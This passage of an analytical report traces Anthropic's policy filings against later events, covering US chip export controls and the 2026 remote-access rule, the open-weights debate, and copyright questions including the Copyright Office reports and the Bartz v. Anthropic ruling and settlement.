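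Policy then moved further from Anthropic's request. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20. By 11 May, the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

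Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet he had also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding approvals.

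That month BIS addressed remote access with an interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary judged these five countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

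The rule has the same aim as Anthropic's 2025 comments on remote access and smuggling through third countries, but it works through licences instead of agreements between governments. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Those events are a more immediate explanation for the rule than a comment filed 19 months earlier.

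As of early December 2026, the government still considers H200 sales to China case by case, and it has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to ABC News. Anthropic had wanted tighter restrictions even on sales of the weaker H20.

The government has also used export controls against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. The order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according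 to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department was treating access to the model as an export, whereas Anthropic had requested a control on model weights. As Reddie pointed out, a company can serve a model to foreign users while its weights stay on American servers. It is unclear whether the law supports treating access as an export.

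### "Never advocated for a ban"

The debate over open models intensified again in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic did not. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

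Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hostile states, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He listed three measures that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated": keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

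Amodei's denial is accurate, since Anthropic did not ask for a ban on open weights in any of its known filings. But some of its requests could have blocked particular open models. In 2023 it wanted to halt the release of any model that exceeded a risk threshold and lacked adequate safeguards, and the safeguards condition would have been hardest to meet for open models. In 2025 its phrase "certain model weights" was vague enough to include open ones. Amodei worded his closing summary more carefully than his opening denial, ruling out a ban on open-weight models "as a category".

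The claim that Anthropic's positions were consistent is weaker. On chips, it holds from early 2025, when Anthropic made export controls central to both its filings, but in 2023 Anthropic had only suggested a registry. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing in 2023, but by March 2025 it was asking for only a conditional mandate.

Distillation fits the claim least well. Neither the March nor the April 2025 filing mentions it, although Anthropic's letter to OSTP proposes many ways to protect American laboratories from theft and monitor their foreign rivals. The omission matters because distillation weakens the case Anthropic was then making for chip controls. In April 2025 Anthropic called computing power the major bottleneck for Chinese AI. In July 2026 Amodei still thought that China could not overtake the United States without American chips, but he acknowledged that distillation could bring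 it within a few months of the American frontier.

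## Copyright: training data and ownership of AI output

Copyright law raises two separate questions about language models. The first is whether developers need permission to train on books, articles and other protected works, and the second is who, if anyone, owns the text a model produces. A court could allow the training and still find that nobody owns the output.

On copyright, Anthropic's June 2023 comments to NTIA dealt only with ownership of AI output. Its October 2023 filing with the Copyright Office dealt mostly with training data but also covered ownership.

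### Who owns the output

In June 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that uncertainty about ownership made it harder to hold anyone accountable for AI output. Courts and copyright offices had held that an AI system cannot own a copyright, but it was unclear who owned the works it generated. AI companies could agree on ownership with customers by contract, but they couldn't be sure what rights they were able to grant. Anthropic thought new ownership laws might be needed, either copyright laws or "sui generis" laws written specifically for AI output.

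In the same answer, Anthropic wrote that the policy goals behind current copyright law "do not apply to AI" and that new frameworks were "urgently needed". Four months later, it told the Copyright Office that language models could fulfil their promise "consistent with the values of the copyright system and existing law". It also wrote that AI output can qualify for copyright.

Anthropic's position on whether ownership needs new laws changed only modestly, but its statements about the purpose of copyright conflict more sharply. In June it said that purpose did not apply to AI. By October it was arguing that copyright exists to encourage people to create new works from old ones, and that models help them do so. Anthropic may have meant the June sentence to cover only ownership, though it did not say so. It had not told NTIA whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works, so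 it had no earlier position on training to reverse.

Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. Radio X's *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023) described Anthropic's filing with the Copyright Office as a preview of arguments it might make in that case. A company that relies on existing law for its defence has good reason not to call that law unfit for AI. That could explain the change in Anthropic's comments, but so could the Copyright Office's more specific questions.

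In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office agreed with the October position, concluding that existing principles were flexible enough to apply to AI output (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). It also found that nobody had made the case for sui generis protection, as ML Strategies noted, so it rejected the idea Anthropic had raised in June.

The office agreed with Anthropic that AI output can qualify for copyright, but only where a human author has determined enough of the expression. Prompts alone do not meet that standard, according to the National Law Review. If a customer types a short request and keeps the output unchanged, probably neither the customer nor the developer owns a copyright in it. A customer who creatively arranges or modifies the output can own those contributions. Customers still have to judge how much of the expression is theirs,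 so some of the uncertainty Anthropic complained of in June remains.

### The argument for training without permission

Anthropic's case for training rests on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers usually train models for profit, but a model does many things that a book does not.
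- **Nature of the work.** Novels and songs get more protection than factual or functional writing. Training data usually includes both.
- **Amount copied.** Training generally involves copying whole works, which counts against the developer unless its purpose justifies copying that much.
- **Effect on the market.** Authors might lose sales, face a flood of competing works or miss out on licence fees.

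Anthropic called its training of Claude a "quintessentially lawful use of materials". It started from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or methods. It argued that training copies works only as an intermediate step in measuring statistical relationships between words, and that nobody owns those relationships. Anthropic called this copying "non-expressive" because it does not pass the author's expression on to a reader.

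Anthropic then cited rulings that had allowed intermediate copying. One allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool because users saw only snippets. Another, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), allowed a company to copy Sega's software to work out how to make compatible games. Anthropic argued that a language model, too, has a wholly different purpose from any particular work in its training data.

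Anthropic argued that Claude does not stop anyone from selling the originals. Claude might increase competition among written works, but in Anthropic's view the legal test is whether a new product substitutes for the original. Anthropic acknowledged that there might be "short-term economic disruption" and wanted policymakers to take it seriously, but to address it outside copyright law.

Rights holders mainly objected to the claim that training is non-expressive. The Authors Guild argued that AI companies seek out published books because of how they are written, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The Association of American Publishers added that training extracts the words an author chose and their order. The objection is serious because word choice and order are a large part of what copyright protects in a text.

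Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rights holders, also argued that the past cases Anthropic relied on carried less weight after *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a Supreme Court decision from May 2023. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that this use served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, and that new expression alone did not make it transformative. Anthropic cited the decision in its own favour because the Court had put so much weight on purpose. Both readings are plausible, since the decision helps a developer more if its model corrects grammar than if it writes novels.

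### Licences for training data

Anthropic considered training fair use, so it saw no legal need for licences. It also argued that always requiring them would be impractical, because nobody actively manages or licenses most works, and text from the web rarely comes with information about who owns it. It said that a royalty large enough to matter to individual creators might make models uneconomic to build. Under such a rule, it argued, only the richest companies could afford the licences, and models might become more biased because their training data would be less varied.

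Anthropic said it was open to discussing "appropriate permission regimes", and it supported ways for rights holders to signal their preferences. But it opposed a European proposal that developers publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works they use, calling this difficult or even impossible to put into practice.

These arguments are persuasive for forum comments and abandoned web pages but much weaker for books in print, whose publishers are easy to find and already sell rights.

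### The Copyright Office's report on training

The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on training on 9 May 2025. The administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. The law firm Manatt wrote in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* that it was unclear how much weight this version would carry, but that it expected courts to find it somewhat persuasive.

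The U.S. Copyright Office quoted Anthropic's argument that training is non-expressive and called arguments of that kind "mistaken". It wrote that language models absorb how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is "the essence of linguistic expression". The research it cited in support included a paper that Anthropic researchers had published six weeks earlier on how Claude plans rhymes when writing poetry.

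The office nevertheless accepted part of Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that training a model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", but that the degree depends on what the model is for. It contrasted a model that moderates online content, whose purpose is very different from that of the books it was trained on, with a model trained on images from an animated series to draw that series' characters. The office also counted effective safeguards against reproducing protected works in a developer's favour, which helps Anthropic because its filing had described such safeguards. It thought that copying entire works could be reasonable, though less clearly so than for Google's book search, which could not have worked without copying whole books.

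The Copyright Office was less receptive to Anthropic's position on market harm. According to the National Law Review, the office considered that AI systems produce content so quickly and in such volume that they could dilute the market for works of the same kind. Anthropic had argued that this sort of competition does not count as market harm.

The Copyright Office saw possible merit in some government intervention in licensing but preferred to let the market develop its own arrangements for now, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The office therefore did not recommend the compulsory licensing scheme Anthropic had warned against, but it also did not accept that developers never need licences.

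### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, on 23 June 2025.

According to the ruling, an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. Anthropic took at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, which its contractors cut up, scanned and threw away.

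The pirated downloads all came before the October 2023 filing. When the Copyright Office asked what Claude was trained on, Anthropic listed publicly available information from the internet, datasets it had obtained commercially, material from users and contractors, and data it had generated itself. It also said it did "legal and ethical diligence" on its data. A reader of the filing would not have guessed that Anthropic held millions of pirated books, though "publicly available" might technically cover a pirate site.

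Alsup applied the four factors separately to the copies used for training, the scanned purchases and the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent library.

| Factor | Training copies | Scanned purchases | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
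| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

On training, Alsup accepted most of what Anthropic had told the Copyright Office. He found the use "exceedingly transformative". He dismissed the complaint that AI would produce an explosion of competing works, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He held that the Copyright Act would not entitle authors to a market for training licences, even if one developed.

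But Alsup did not need the premise that training is non-expressive. He accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that Anthropic chose books for the quality of their writing and that its models had memorised them. He gave more weight to Claude's filters, which kept infringing text from reaching users, and wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if users had seen such text. He also likened training to a person reading books and learning to write. The Copyright Office had rejected that comparison six weeks earlier, partly because people remember books imperfectly while developers make perfect copies.

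Alsup rejected Anthropic's argument that the pirated library was part of training. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding not to train on them, so he treated the library as a separate use that needed its own justification. He also distinguished *Sega*, which Anthropic had cited in 2023, because the company in that case had bought the games before copying them. This leaves a gap in the 2023 argument, because *Sega* may allow someone who has obtained a work lawfully to make further copies, but it doesn't show that a developer can take the first copy without paying.

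The ruling also contains evidence about whether licensing is practical. In spring 2024 Anthropic sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Another large technology company soon reached an agreement with a publisher. Alsup thought Anthropic might have obtained licences if it had kept talking.

Rights holders welcomed the part of the ruling on piracy. But Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argued that Alsup had misread *Warhol* and glossed over the effect on the market. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of market harm. But he took the threat of market dilution much more seriously than Alsup had.

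Anthropic settled before the trial over the pirated copies. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). By the time a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments, covering about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

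Because the case settled, no appeals court decided whether Alsup was right about training. As of December 2026, Anthropic can still cite his ruling as a strong precedent, but it does not bind judges in other cases. It also does not protect a developer whose model reproduces copyrighted text for users.

### Copyright and the AI Action Plan

Anthropic did not mention copyright in its March 2025 letter to OSTP. OSTP's request for comments had listed intellectual property among the AI policy topics that commenters could address, as the U.S. Copyright Office pointed out. A week later, OpenAI answered the same request by urging the government to preserve AI companies' ability to learn from copyrighted material, warning that the United States could otherwise lose its lead to China. Google also raised copyright.

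Anthropic's silence on copyright does not show that it had changed its mind. Only weeks earlier, it had asked Alsup for permission to seek an early ruling on fair use. It may have preferred to leave the matter to the courts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was also fighting copyright lawsuits and raised the subject anyway. July's AI Action Plan contained no recommendation on copyright and training, so OpenAI gained nothing in the plan by asking.
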